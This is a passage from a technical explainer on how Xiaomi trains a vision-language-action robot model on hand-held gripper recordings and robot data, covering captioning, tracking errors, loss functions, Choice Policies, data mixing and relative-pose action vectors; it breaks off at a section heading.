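| 10–20 seconds | The right gripper lifts the pink pillow and carries it towards another pillow. |
| 20–30 seconds | The pink pillow comes to rest to the left of the other pillow. The right gripper opens and moves away. |

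The command covers the whole task without specifying how to do it. Each description covers only its own ten seconds but specifies which gripper moves and where the object ends up.

Nobody has to find the start and end of a task to write this kind of description, because every segment has a first and a last frame with a change between them, even if the cut falls while the pillow is in the air. But a command fits a segment only if the segment contains the action it asks for. If the middle segment were labelled "place the pillow", the model would learn to respond to that command by carrying the pillow without putting it down.

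The captioning model's input also includes the outcome. If the person drops the pillow, an accurate caption can describe it falling to the floor, so the text still matches the movement. Labelling the same clip with the original command would present a failed attempt as a success during training.

During training, the policy receives the current image and the description, and must produce the recorded movement. Xiaomi's project page describes this as learning to drive the scene towards the change in the text. The description adds information that the image lacks, such as which of two pillows an open gripper above them will move to. It also makes the task easier than the robot's eventual one, because a person giving a command rarely says which gripper to use or where it should be ten seconds later. Post-training has to prepare the policy for these less detailed commands.

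### Cuts in the wrong place and wrong captions

Splitting recordings into equal-length segments removes the need to find task boundaries, but a segment may not show the purpose of a movement. If a clip begins with a gripper holding a jar in front of an open refrigerator, the person may be taking the jar out or putting it in. The caption may be wrong if only the previous segment shows which. Longer segments reduce this problem but are more likely to include several actions, so the policy has to infer from the image which of them comes next. Very short segments may show almost no change to describe. Guo and colleagues do not compare different segment lengths.

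Pauses cause a similar problem: if the person stops to think, nothing changes, so the caption has nothing useful to describe. Xiaomi removes idle parts from its post-training data for this reason, but doesn't mention doing the same for pre-training.

The VLM may also describe what is visible incorrectly. It may confuse left and right, misname a half-hidden object or miss that a lid did not close. Such mistakes are more likely in video from a moving gripper, because the whole picture shifts with the hand. An error rate of 1% would mean 360,000 wrong captions out of 36 million. If the errors are random, the correct captions may outweigh them. But a consistent mistake, such as always calling the left gripper the right one in a certain camera position, would teach the policy the wrong meaning of the words.

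Simple AI deals with the risk by keeping people involved. The person recording marks the boundaries between subtasks, and a model drafts the labels and gives each a confidence score. Human reviewers then check a sample, concentrating on labels with low scores. Full review would be impossible at Xiaomi's scale. Guo and colleagues report no estimate of the error rate, though checking 10,000 captions at 30 seconds each would give a usable one and take only 83 hours.

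### Errors in the recorded path

A wrong path does more direct damage than a wrong caption, because the DiT learns to reproduce the path. Chi and colleagues compared their SLAM results with a motion-capture system and found an average error of 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in orientation. For a fingertip 20 centimetres from the tracked point, 3.5 degrees adds another 12 millimetres of error. An error of that size hardly matters when handling a pillow, but even a smaller one can make a sheet of paper miss the slot of a printer tray.

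SLAM can also fail outright when the camera sees too little texture, as with a plain white wall, or when fast movement blurs the picture. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) cites an earlier finding that less than 60% of recordings from the original UMI gripper remain usable after processing. At a 60% rate, a team would have to record about 167,000 hours to keep 100,000. Xiaomi does not specify whether it counted its total before or after such losses.

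Newer devices show that hand-held recording can be much more reliable. *Tacinf* (2026) reports that another project obtained a higher share of valid recordings on one task after replacing UMI's SLAM with the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. Simple AI's device has an average error of 3 millimetres within a normal workspace. The company reconstructs 98% of its recordings and can replay 98% of those on a simulated robot, or about 96% of all recordings.

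In the original UMI design, the images from two grippers can be up to a sixtieth of a second apart, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 8 millimetres. Simple AI triggers all its sensors with one electrical signal and keeps the timing difference below 40 microseconds.

### Movements that a robot cannot reproduce

A robot may be unable to copy a movement even if the gripper tracked it perfectly. For example, a person can reach round a cabinet door with an elbow position that no robot arm can copy. The gripper records only where the hand went, so the data doesn't show that the movement is impossible for a robot. *YUBI* gives another example, in which people slide a gripper sideways just above a table, where a robot's arm would hit the surface.

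Several teams therefore test each recording on a simulated robot. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-UMI-Dream*, calculate the joint angles that a particular robot would need and discard the whole episode if the robot cannot follow the path or the movements are unusually abrupt. *HandUMI* (2026) describes a similar check for seven two-armed robots. Discarding single segments would make more sense for Xiaomi's long episodes, since one bad reach would otherwise remove two and a half minutes of data.

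Guo and colleagues describe no check of this kind for their pre-training data. They may not need a strict one, because a movement that is impossible for one arm can be easy for another on a wheeled base. Pre-training is also meant to teach movement in general, and the robot recordings in post-training can correct habits that do not suit the robot, although post-training uses far less data.

The hand-held gripper can also differ from the robot's. *HandUMI* warns that transfer may suffer if the fingertips touch objects differently or the jaws open along a different path. The device in *RDT2* copies the robot's gripper exactly for this reason. A motor also responds more slowly than a hand. Yuan and colleagues measured an average error of 12.49 millimetres between the intended and actual opening of a robot's gripper over six seconds. They reduced it to 2.85 millimetres by sending commands earlier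 and exaggerating them slightly. Data cleaning cannot solve this problem because the recording is correct and the delay arises on the robot.

### How much data quality matters for transfer

Simple AI ran the most direct comparison between gripper data and teleoperation. It trained three robot models on each kind of data separately and tested them on the same robot, with 960 attempts in total. With gripper data, the models' success rates were 2.5 percentage points lower, 3.1 points higher and 0.6 points lower than with teleoperation, all within the range of chance. Good hand-held data can therefore replace robot data for at least some tasks. The company did not test a deliberately degraded version of its recordings, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to accurate tracking.

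A model trained on both gripper and robot recordings may not fully connect the two on its own. *UMI-Bridge*, from Tsinghua University and Simple AI, trained π0.5 on a mixture of both and reached 73.3% success on three tasks. It then added a training signal that pushes the model to represent similar movements in similar ways, whether a person or a robot performed them. With the same recordings, success rose to 91.7%, a difference of 11 out of 60 attempts. Xiaomi's much larger corpus might reduce the problem.

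Depth information can also help. Yuan and colleagues pre-trained a model on 605 hours of gripper recordings with measured distances. Success in simulation fell by 5.75 percentage points when they left the distances out. Guo and colleagues mention no depth measurements, so their model presumably has to infer distance from ordinary images.

Xiaomi's own tests show that its gripper data improves the finished robot despite the errors in the data. The tests do not show whether 50,000 cleaner hours would have worked as well as 100,000. Outside teams can study that question on a smaller scale with HiFi-UMI-2K, 2,000 hours of checked recordings that Simple AI released under a licence allowing commercial use.

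## Pre-training: the losses and the data mix

Once the recordings are cut and captioned, Xiaomi trains the VLM and the DiT on them together. Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. Guo and colleagues add up three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{Flow}} + L_{\text{Regression}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{NTP}}$$

| Term | Training data | What the model has to produce | Purpose |
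|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Gripper recordings | The direction from noise to the recorded movement | Trains the DiT, which controls the robot |
| Regression | Gripper recordings | Several candidate movements from the VLM, with an error estimate for each | Trains the VLM to pick out what matters for movement |
| NTP (next-token prediction) | Images with text | The next token of the text | Preserves the VLM's knowledge of images and language |

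The flow term is the flow-matching loss described earlier. Next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model, gives each token a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the VLM gives to the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9.

The factor of 0.1 reduces the text loss's influence on the parameters. The three losses have different units, so one could dominate if they were added without weights. In the earlier single-number example, an error of 0.3 in the DiT's output gave a flow loss of 0.09. A text loss of 0.69 would be almost eight times as large, but the factor reduces it to 0.069. This comparison is rough, because training depends on how quickly each loss changes with the parameters as well as on its size.

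### Why the VLM also predicts movements

Qwen3-VL learned to describe pictures, so its keys and values may encode that a shoe is beside a cabinet but not exactly where a gripper could grasp the shoe. The regression loss trains the VLM to encode such details by making it predict movements too.

Xiaomi appends state, action and score tokens to the images and caption in the VLM's input. The state tokens hold the gripper's position. The action tokens gather information from the rest of the input through attention, and the network turns them into K candidate action chunks. The score tokens produce one score for each candidate.

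The action tokens get their information from the keys and values of the image tokens, so training has to change the weights that compute these keys and values to make the candidates more accurate. The DiT uses the same keys and values, so it benefits from the regression loss without using the candidates. The candidates are needed only during training, since the robot carries out the DiT's chunk.

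### Choice Policies

If the VLM predicted only one movement, it would have the same problem as in the example of the boot in front of the shoe. Half of the recorded routes are at −0.8 and half are at 0.8, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0, where the gripper hits the boot.

Xiaomi measures the error of a candidate by its L1 distance from the recorded movement, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Changing the measure does not solve the problem. For a single prediction x between the two routes, the average L1 error is

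$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|x+0.8| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x-0.8| = 0.8$$

wherever x lies, so training would have no reason to prefer either route to the boot.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the solution for humanoid robots in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*. The network proposes several chunks, and training corrects only the one closest to the recorded movement. If one candidate is near the left-hand route and another near the right-hand one, each recording improves only the candidate it resembles, so neither moves towards the middle.

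With e for the error of a candidate and σ for its score, the calculation is

$$e_k=\lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}-\mathbf{a}\rVert_1, \qquad k^\star=\arg\min_k e_k, \qquad L_{\text{Regression}} = e_{k^\star} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\sigma_k-e_k)^2$$

Qi and colleagues use the same form, but they measure e by the squared error, while Xiaomi uses L1. The first part of the loss corrects the closest candidate. The second trains each score to predict the error of its own candidate, so a low score indicates a promising movement.

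Suppose that the VLM proposes three candidates with errors of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20, and that its scores are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20.

| Candidate | Error | Does training correct the movement? | Score | Target for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | No | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Candidate B contributes its error of 0.05. The scores are off by 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and the mean square of these, (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.007, brings the total to about 0.057. Training moves B closer to the recording, raises A's score and lowers B's. The errors are treated as fixed targets for the scores, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by making C worse or better to match a wrong score, which would defeat the purpose of leaving C alone.

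Qi and colleagues tested the method on a robot that picked up a plate, passed it from one hand to the other and put it in a dishwasher rack. They trained it on 100 demonstrations, with five candidates, and compared several ways of using the candidates.

| How the robot used the five candidates | Successful handovers | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Took the one with the best score | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
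| Took one at random | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Averaged all five | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Always took the same one (best case) | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The difference between seven insertions and none is too large to be chance, so averaging does as much harm in practice as the boot example suggests. The candidates also specialised, with the robot consistently using one for reaching and the handover, and mostly another for grasping. The evidence that Choice Policies outperform other methods is weaker. A diffusion policy, which also starts from noise, made five insertions out of ten, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

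The scores also have a weakness when two routes are equally common. Suppose a third candidate sits at 0, in the path of the boot. It is never the closest, so training never corrects it. Its squared error is always 0.64, while a candidate on either route has an error of 0 half the time and 2.56 the other half, an average of 1.28. If the scores predicted average squared error, the candidate in the path of the boot would therefore score best. With L1, all three candidates average 0.8, so the scores would not distinguish the bad one from the other two. This matters less for Xiaomi's robot than for one that carries out the chosen candidate, because the DiT produces its movements.

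### The shortcut that Xiaomi had to block

The DiT can attend to the VLM's keys and values, but the model performed worse when Guo and colleagues let the DiT attend to those of the action tokens. They suspect that the DiT was copying the VLM's predictions instead of computing the movement from the images and the caption.

The earlier example shows why copying would pay. The recorded value was 0.8, and the DiT received a mixture of −0.1 at τ = 0.25. If the action tokens contain a candidate of 0.75, the DiT can calculate

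$$\frac{0.75-(-0.1)}{1-0.25}\approx 1.13$$

The correct velocity is 1.2, so the flow loss is only about 0.004, and the DiT has not used the images at all.

A DiT that copies the VLM's candidates would still produce movements on a real robot, since the VLM could supply candidates there too. But those movements would be little better than the VLM's own guesses, and the DiT would have learned little about correcting them. The candidates are also likely to be less accurate in an unfamiliar hallway than on clips the VLM has trained on, and the DiT would repeat their mistakes.

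Guo and colleagues solved the problem by hiding the action tokens from the DiT. An attention mask sets the weight of those tokens to zero, so the DiT has to use the image and instruction tokens. They give no numbers for the comparison, so the size of the performance drop is unknown, and copying is still only suspected. This could be tested by giving the DiT the action tokens from a different clip. If its output changed to match that clip, it would be copying.

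Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, separates the two kinds of prediction more strictly. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues trained a VLM to predict movements as tokens while a smaller network generated them by flow matching. An attention mask stops each from attending to the other's actions. This design did much better at putting household items in a drawer than HybridVLA, in which the VLM's action tokens can attend to the noisy movements. The result supports keeping the predictions apart, but it is only indirect evidence for Xiaomi's explanation, because information leaked in the opposite direction and HybridVLA also used a simpler way of turning movements into tokens.

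### Mixing in images and text

Xiaomi mixes vision-language data and gripper data at a ratio of 1:9. The vision-language data consists of images with text and contains no movements to imitate. The team assembled it for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, where it made up a seventh of the mix instead of a tenth.

The mix is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones. Training adjusts parameters to predict gripper movements, and any of these parameters may also have helped the VLM recognise objects or understand sentences. The captions of the gripper clips do little to prevent forgetting, since they all describe grippers and the things they handle. A model trained only on these clips could become worse at telling a printer from a scanner, or at understanding "the shoe nearest the door", without any rise in its movement losses. When the mix includes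 text examples, such a decline raises the next-token loss, which training works to reduce.

Driess and colleagues found that this kind of mixing helps a robot. They tested a mobile robot on moving objects that were not in its training data from a kitchen counter into a drawer. Adding vision-language data was particularly important for picking the object named in the instruction. Their robot used a different VLM, and they did not test Xiaomi's one-to-nine ratio.

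The text's effect on training depends on how the code averages the losses as well as on the proportion of text in the mix. If the code averages each loss over its own examples, the text has a weight of 0.1 and each movement loss a weight of 1. If it averages over the whole mixed batch, of which text makes up a tenth, the text's weight falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, against 0.9 for each movement loss. That is a ninetieth of the weight of each movement loss instead of a tenth. A team that copies the ratio and the factor without checking the averaging could end up with far weaker protection.

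Guo and colleagues do not test whether the VLM's skills survived pre-training. The robot tests offer some indirect evidence, since storing shoes requires recognising them, but the model could have learned to do that from the gripper data, which includes shoes. A direct test would ask Qwen3-VL the same questions about images before and after pre-training. Without one, it is unclear whether a tenth of the mix is enough, or more than the model needs.

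### Getting more training from each pass

Xiaomi uses two measures to speed up training. One addresses the varying lengths of the text examples. A computer usually processes a batch as a rectangular table, so it pads the shorter examples with empty tokens to match the longest. If a batch contains four examples with 200, 350, 500 and 1,150 tokens, the table has 4 × 1,150 = 4,600 places for 2,200 real tokens, and more than half of the computation is wasted on padding.

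Guo and colleagues instead pack all the vision-language tokens of a batch into one long sequence, which would have 2,200 tokens in this example. Packing requires a mask that keeps each example's tokens from attending to those of other examples. Without it, the VLM could use another example's picture to answer a question, and would learn false associations. With the mask, packing saves time without changing what the model learns.

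The other measure, the four DiT exercises for each pass through the VLM, makes training steadier as well as cheaper. Each exercise gives a slightly different estimate of how the parameters should change, partly because the clips differ and partly because the noise is random. If a batch has B clips and n exercises per clip, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n}\right)$$

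where the two σ² terms are the variances due to the clips and to the noise. Extra exercises reduce only the part due to the noise.

Whether four is a good number depends on how much of the variance comes from the noise. Suppose the noise causes three times as much variance as the clips. The bracket is then 1 + 3 = 4 with one exercise per clip and 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 with four, so training with one exercise would need about 2.3 times as many clips to be equally steady. By the earlier parameter count, each of those clips takes 5.0 billion, so the total is 11.4 billion, compared with 6.8 billion for one clip with four exercises. Sixteen exercises would allow fewer clips, but the total would still be higher, at about 9.5 billion. Four is close to the best choice in this invented case, but fewer would be better if the noise caused less of the variance.

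### Do the DiT's errors reach the VLM?

The regression and next-token losses change the VLM directly, but Guo and colleagues do not say whether the flow loss changes it too. It could, because the gradient, which measures how each parameter contributed to the error, can pass from the DiT through the attention step into the VLM.

A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), describes damage to the VLM's knowledge and slower training as known risks of adding an untrained action generator. The remedy it gives is knowledge insulation, the method of Driess and colleagues. In the notation used earlier for the DiT's attention step, the method changes the calculation to

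$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{DiT}}\,[\text{sg}(K_{\text{VLM}});K_{\text{DiT}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[\text{sg}(V_{\text{VLM}});V_{\text{DiT}}]$$

where sg stands for stop-gradient. As *FineART* (2026) explains in its account of a two-armed robot model, the operator leaves the numbers unchanged when the model makes a prediction but treats them as constants when the computer calculates gradients. The DiT can still use everything in the cache, while the gradient of the flow loss for every parameter of the VLM becomes zero.

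Insulation makes sense only if the VLM learns about movement in some other way. When Driess and colleagues froze the VLM completely, the robot scored 0%, because a VLM trained only on images and text had not learned the features that the action generator needed. Their insulated VLM learns those features by predicting movements as tokens. Predicting the tokens adds about 20% to the computation for each training step, but π0, which relies on the flow loss alone, needed 7.5 times as many steps to clear a table about as well.

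Their evidence for blocking the gradient is more mixed when the VLM itself predicts movements. In the drawer task, a version without the block had trouble following instructions. In other tests, a version without it followed them well, as long as its training included vision-language data. Xiaomi's recipe includes that data and a regression loss for the VLM, so it may work adequately with or without the block. But if Xiaomi lets the gradient through, the text examples need to prevent more damage to the VLM, and the lack of a test of the VLM's skills matters more.

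*LabVLA* (2026) similarly combines a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a DiT, in its case to control laboratory robots. It blocks the gradient to avoid weakening the model's understanding of instructions and its recognition of rare instruments. But letting the gradient through would adapt the cache to what the DiT needs, and in a run over 100,000 hours of data, the DiT may not stay untrained long enough to do lasting harm.

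We can't tell from the weights in Xiaomi's formula whether the team blocked the gradient. When the gradient is blocked, the flow loss and the other losses train separate parameters, so Driess and colleagues could give the flow loss a weight of 1, as Xiaomi does. But *LabVLA* also blocks the gradient and uses a weight of 10, and a team could use a weight of 1 without blocking it.

The release includes post-training code, according to TechNode, which can show whether the flow loss updates the VLM during post-training. In PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, a stop-gradient usually appears as a call to "detach" on the cached keys and values. A more reliable check is to run one training step with only the flow loss and look at the gradients of the VLM's parameters. If they are all zero or absent, the code insulates the VLM from that loss. Xiaomi could still have used a different setting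 in pre-training.

### Undisclosed training settings

Guo and colleagues do not disclose the number of candidates, batch size, learning rate, number of training steps or computing power they used. With too few candidates, the VLM cannot cover all the sensible movements in a scene, and with too many, some may never be closest to a recording and so never improve. Qi and colleagues used five, which is a reasonable starting point, but their network learned a single task from 100 demonstrations.

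The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and a suitable value depends on the batch size. Too high a rate can erase Qwen3-VL's existing knowledge before the text examples have any effect, but the DiT may learn too slowly to make use of the data if the rate is too low.

The amount of data gives only a loose idea of the cost. The 100,000 hours contain 360 million seconds. Suppose that training uses one starting moment per second and 1,000 tokens for each. A transformer needs about six operations per parameter and token in training, so one pass over the data with the 4.4-billion-parameter VLM would take

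$$6 \times 4.4\times10^{9} \times 1{,}000 \times 3.6\times10^{8} \approx 9.5\times10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 6,600 hours. If training used 30 starting moments per second instead, it would need almost 200,000 hours. A team planning its own pre-training would have to measure the processor time on a small part of its data first.

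## Post-training: from grippers to robots and from descriptions to commands

After pre-training, the model can move a hand-held gripper towards a described change in the scene. A household robot has arms, a waist and wheels instead of a person holding the gripper, and people give it commands instead of describing what each gripper will do next. Post-training addresses both differences together, using the same losses as pre-training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, the team's earlier paper, used "post-training" differently, to mean a set of techniques for making the robot's movements fast and smooth.

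### The data and who labels it

Xiaomi recorded over 7,200 hours of data with its own robots, some with two arms on a fixed base and others with arms on a wheeled base. According to Xiaomi's project page, the robots worked in real homes on jobs such as tidying a sofa and putting away kitchenware. Guo and colleagues added over 1,000 hours of labelled gripper recordings and three public datasets of robot recordings: RT-1 (2022), Bridge V2 (2023) and DROID (2024). They report a total of about 10,000 hours, so the public datasets account for roughly 1,800.

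| Data | Hours | Who cuts the recordings | Who writes the commands | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's robots | over 7,200 | People | Qwen3.5 | 85% |
| Labelled gripper recordings | over 1,000 | People | People | 5% |
| Public robot datasets | about 1,800 | Not specified | Not specified | 5% |
| Images with text | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5% |

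Each command has to match a whole action, so people mark where each action starts and ends instead of using equal-length segments. Watching 8,200 hours once at playback speed would take one person about four years of full-time work, which a small team can manage.

After a person marks a robot clip, Qwen3.5 only has to name the action in it, which is easier than finding the action in a long recording. The model can still name the wrong object or hand. Guo and colleagues report no error rate for these labels and do not mention removing failed attempts. Failed attempts do more harm here than in pre-training, because a command describes what the person intended, even if the clip shows something else.

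### What a command leaves out

The published examples of human-written commands are more exact than what someone at home would probably say, such as "put the shoes away". One command is to move silver-packaged snacks from a white basket into the nearest transparent box on the fourth level of a shelf. Another is to pick up a white sports shoe with the left hand and wipe it with the right. Three of the five examples specify which hand to use, and two combine a pair of actions.

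Probability notation makes the difference between commands and descriptions clearer. Let c be the next change in the scene, such as a gripper closing on a shoe. If the command l affects the movement only through the change it calls for, then

$$p(\mathbf{a}\mid \mathbf{o},l)=\sum_{c} p(\mathbf{a}\mid \mathbf{o},c)\;p(c\mid \mathbf{o},l)$$

Pre-training teaches the model the first factor, producing a movement for a given change, and post-training adds the second, choosing which change should come next. The network does not calculate this sum explicitly, but if it has learned something similar, it can reuse the movements from 100,000 hours of recordings and needs far less data to learn which of them a command requires.

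For the command "put the shoes in the cabinet", what has to change next depends on the scene. A gripper has to open the door if the cabinet is closed, or grasp a shoe if the door is open and the grippers are empty. The command stays the same throughout, so the model has to infer from the current images how much of the task is done.

That works well for storing shoes, because a shoe is visibly either on the floor or on the shelf. Wiping a shoe is harder because a half-wiped white shoe can look much like a clean one. The model keeps no record of the strokes it has made, so it may stop too early or wipe for too long.

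### Why most samples come from Xiaomi's robots

During post-training, Guo and colleagues sample vision-language data, public robot data, labelled gripper data and data from Xiaomi's robots at a ratio of 0.5:0.5:0.5:8.5, shown as percentages in the table. Per hour of available data, they sample the recordings from Xiaomi's robots about 2.4 times as often as the labelled gripper data and about four times as often as the public robot data.

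The imbalance was larger in the tests, where the team used only a varied subset of its own robot recordings to limit overfitting (memorising the training data instead of learning from it). The team does not give the subset's size, but if it was half, each remaining hour came up twice as often. Repetition normally makes overfitting worse, so the benefit presumably came from leaving out near-identical recordings that would have crowded out rarer ones.

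Guo and colleagues don't explain the three small shares, but each has a plausible use. The images with text probably help the VLM keep its knowledge of objects and language, as in pre-training. They may help less in post-training, because their share falls from 10% to 5%. If the code averages the losses over the whole mixed batch, the weight of the text loss falls from 1/90 to 1/190 of the weight of each movement loss.

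The labelled gripper recordings may connect the two stages. They pair commands with a device the model has already trained on, so it can learn to follow commands without adapting to a new body at the same time. They may also cover tasks that Xiaomi never recorded on its robots. *UMI-Bridge* tested two tasks for which it had gripper recordings but no robot recordings: placing a cup on a coaster and putting a snack in a tray. A model trained only on gripper data succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts. Adding robot recordings of three other tasks raised that to 27. This suggests that the robot recordings helped, though the difference could still be due to chance.

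The public datasets show other arms, cameras and rooms, which may keep the model from specialising too much in Xiaomi's machines. This would matter most to an outside team with a different robot. The datasets make up 5% of the samples, so their influence is probably modest.

### Describing a movement from the gripper's point of view

Different arms need different commands for the same movement. A six-joint arm has six joint angles, a seven-joint arm has seven, and a hand-held gripper has none. Positions measured from a robot's base have a similar problem because, as Chi and colleagues point out, they have a clear meaning only for one placement of that base.

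Guo and colleagues therefore use the relative poses introduced earlier for hand-held recordings. For an arm, the action i steps ahead is

$$\mathbf{a}_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$$

where T is the gripper's current pose measured from the robot's base, and T̂ is its target pose.

On a flat surface, a pose consists of two coordinates, x and y, and a heading θ, measured anticlockwise from the x-axis. As a matrix it is

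$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta&x\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta&y\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose two robots each move a gripper 15 centimetres in the direction its fingers point. Their base frames, the axes each robot uses to measure positions, are at right angles to each other.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Current pose (x, y, heading) | 40 cm, 10 cm, 0° | 20 cm, 30 cm, 90° |
| Target pose (x, y, heading) | 55 cm, 10 cm, 0° | 20 cm, 45 cm, 90° |
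| Change in x and y | 15 cm, 0 cm | 0 cm, 15 cm |
| Action (forward, left, turn) | 15 cm, 0 cm, 0° | 15 cm, 0 cm, 0° |

For robot B, the formula gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-30\\-1&0&20\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&20\\1&0&45\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&15\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand column of the result contains the movement, 15 centimetres forward and none sideways. The block of ones and zeros at the top left means the gripper does not turn. Robot A's matrices give the same result, so the network can learn a single action for both robots. To carry it out, each robot multiplies its current pose by the action to get a target in its own base frame, then calculates the joint angles that reach it.

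The formula uses the target pose, which can differ from the pose the arm reaches because motors need time to respond. Chi and colleagues put hardware delays at a few to hundreds of milliseconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds is 5 centimetres behind its target. If the model learned the poses the arm reached and then sent them as commands, the arm would fall behind by another 5 centimetres. Learning the targets avoids this extra lag. But a hand-held gripper receives no commands, so the path of the person's hand has to serve as the target.

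### Giving every gripper the same axes

Relative poses remove differences between base frames but not between the grippers' own axes. One manufacturer may call the direction of the fingers x and another may call it y. Let F be the fixed rotation between the two conventions. It applies on the gripper's side of the pose, so it does not cancel:

$$(T_tF)^{-1}(\hat{T}_{t+i}F)=F^{-1}\left(T_t^{-1}\hat{T}_{t+i}\right)F$$

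If a copy of robot A had its gripper axes turned 90 degrees clockwise, x would point right and y would point forward. It would record the same forward movement as 0 and 15, which mean "15 centimetres to the left" on robots A and B. A model that has learned 15 and 0 for "forward" would move this robot's gripper to the right.

To prevent this, Guo and colleagues orient the gripper frames the same way in all robot and hand-held data, in both training stages. A team has to settle this convention before pre-training, because changing it later would change the meaning of every movement the model has learned. Anyone adapting the model to a new robot has to use the same convention. A simple check is to command a movement of 5 centimetres forward and see whether the gripper moves in the direction its fingers point.

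The team mentions the orientation of the frames but not the position of their origins, which also matters when a gripper turns. Suppose one frame has its origin at the fingertips and another at the wrist, 15 centimetres behind them. If the gripper turns by 30 degrees around its fingertips, the fingertip origin stays in place, while the wrist origin moves by 2 × 15 × sin 15° ≈ 7.8 centimetres. Moving the gripper straight forward would not reveal the mismatch, so the check should include a turn.

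*Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which combines human and robot recordings, also found that a shared format for gripper poses does not make the reference frames match. It converts wrist paths into the frame of the camera that filmed them and aligns the wrist axes in a separate step. Matching frames does not remove every difference. The robot and hand-held data in *UMI-Bridge* already shared a relative-pose format, yet the extra training signal described earlier still helped. But a version that learned only from image changes, without movement labels, reduced success from 73.3% to 53.3%.

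### One action vector for every robot

Robots also differ in which parts they can move. Guo and colleagues represent a wheeled base's movement by its velocity and a waist's movement by how far it moves from its current position. If a robot drives forward at 0.3 metres per second while its waist rises from 80 to 90 centimetres, the base entry is 0.3 metres per second and the waist entry at the end of the rise is 10 centimetres. The team does not explain why it uses velocity for the base, but one practical reason would be that wheels slip, which makes a base's exact position harder to track than an arm's.

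All of these numbers go into a single action vector, a list with a fixed place for each part of the body. A robot that lacks a part has no correct value for its entries. Xiaomi handles this with a mask, m, which is 1 for the entries a robot has and 0 for the rest. The flow loss becomes

$$L_{\text{Flow}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}m_j\left(v_{i,j}-(a_{i,j}-\epsilon_{i,j})\right)^2$$

where i runs over the moments in the chunk and j over the entries of the vector.

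Xiaomi has not published the length of its vector. *UMI-Bridge* uses ten numbers per arm: three for position, six for orientation and one for the gripper's opening. An illustrative vector for two arms, with three more numbers for the base and one for the waist, would have 24 entries and the following masks.

| Part of the vector | Entries | Fixed robot with one arm | Two hand-held grippers | Mobile robot with two arms |
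|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm and gripper | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right arm and gripper | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Entries that count | 24 | 10 | 20 | 24 |

A fixed one-armed robot has no waist or mobile base. If the DiT's errors for this robot were 0.1 for an arm entry, 0.3 for the waist and 0.5 for the base, their squares would add 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.35 to the loss without a mask, and 0.34 of that would come from the missing parts. With the mask, only the 0.01 for the arm counts.

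Filling the missing entries with zeros and training on them would harm training, because zero is a meaningful value. When a mobile robot stands at a kitchen counter, its base velocity is zero, and the model should learn to keep it still there, whereas data from a fixed arm at a similar counter provides no evidence about driving.

The mask leaves two details to check in the code. The first is how training fills the missing entries in the noisy chunk that enters the DiT. The mask removes these entries from the loss, but they still have places in the chunk, and the robot has to fill those places the same way as in training. The second is whether the code divides each loss by the number of unmasked entries. If it doesn't, a sample from the mobile robot in the table contributes 2.4 times as many error terms as one from the one-armed robot, which would further reduce the influence of one-armed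 recordings.

Hand-held grippers have no base or waist, so the mask would exclude the base and waist entries throughout pre-training. The model would then have to learn to drive the base and raise the waist from the robot data alone. *Open-HumanWAM* leaves locomotion out of its action space because head and body movements in first-person video are irregular and mostly unrelated to the task.

Walking may cause a further mismatch. If a person carries a gripper 50 centimetres across a room without moving their arm, the recording shows the gripper moving 50 centimetres. If a robot drives the same distance with its arm still, and measures the gripper's pose from its moving base, the arm action is zero and the movement appears only in the base velocity. Post-training would have to teach the model to divide such a movement between the wheels and the arm. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this case.

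### Pauses in the recordings

The team removes idle stretches from the post-training recordings because they add noise and teach the model nothing useful. Pauses are especially harmful to a model without memory. Suppose that the people recording often stopped just before grasping a shoe, so that the model produces a motionless chunk with probability p in that situation. After a motionless chunk the images are the same as before, and the model again stands still with probability p. The expected number of motionless chunks before it moves is

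$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.25 at p = 0.2, which is barely noticeable, and 4 at p = 0.8, where the robot seems to have stopped working.

Removing too much is also risky, because a task can require one hand to hold still, as when one hand steadies a shoe while the other wipes it. A filter applied to each arm separately could discard the steady hand's data as idle. A filter that removes only stretches in which nothing moves would keep it. Guo and colleagues do not give their rule or the threshold below which a movement counts as idle.

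### Forgetting the pre-training

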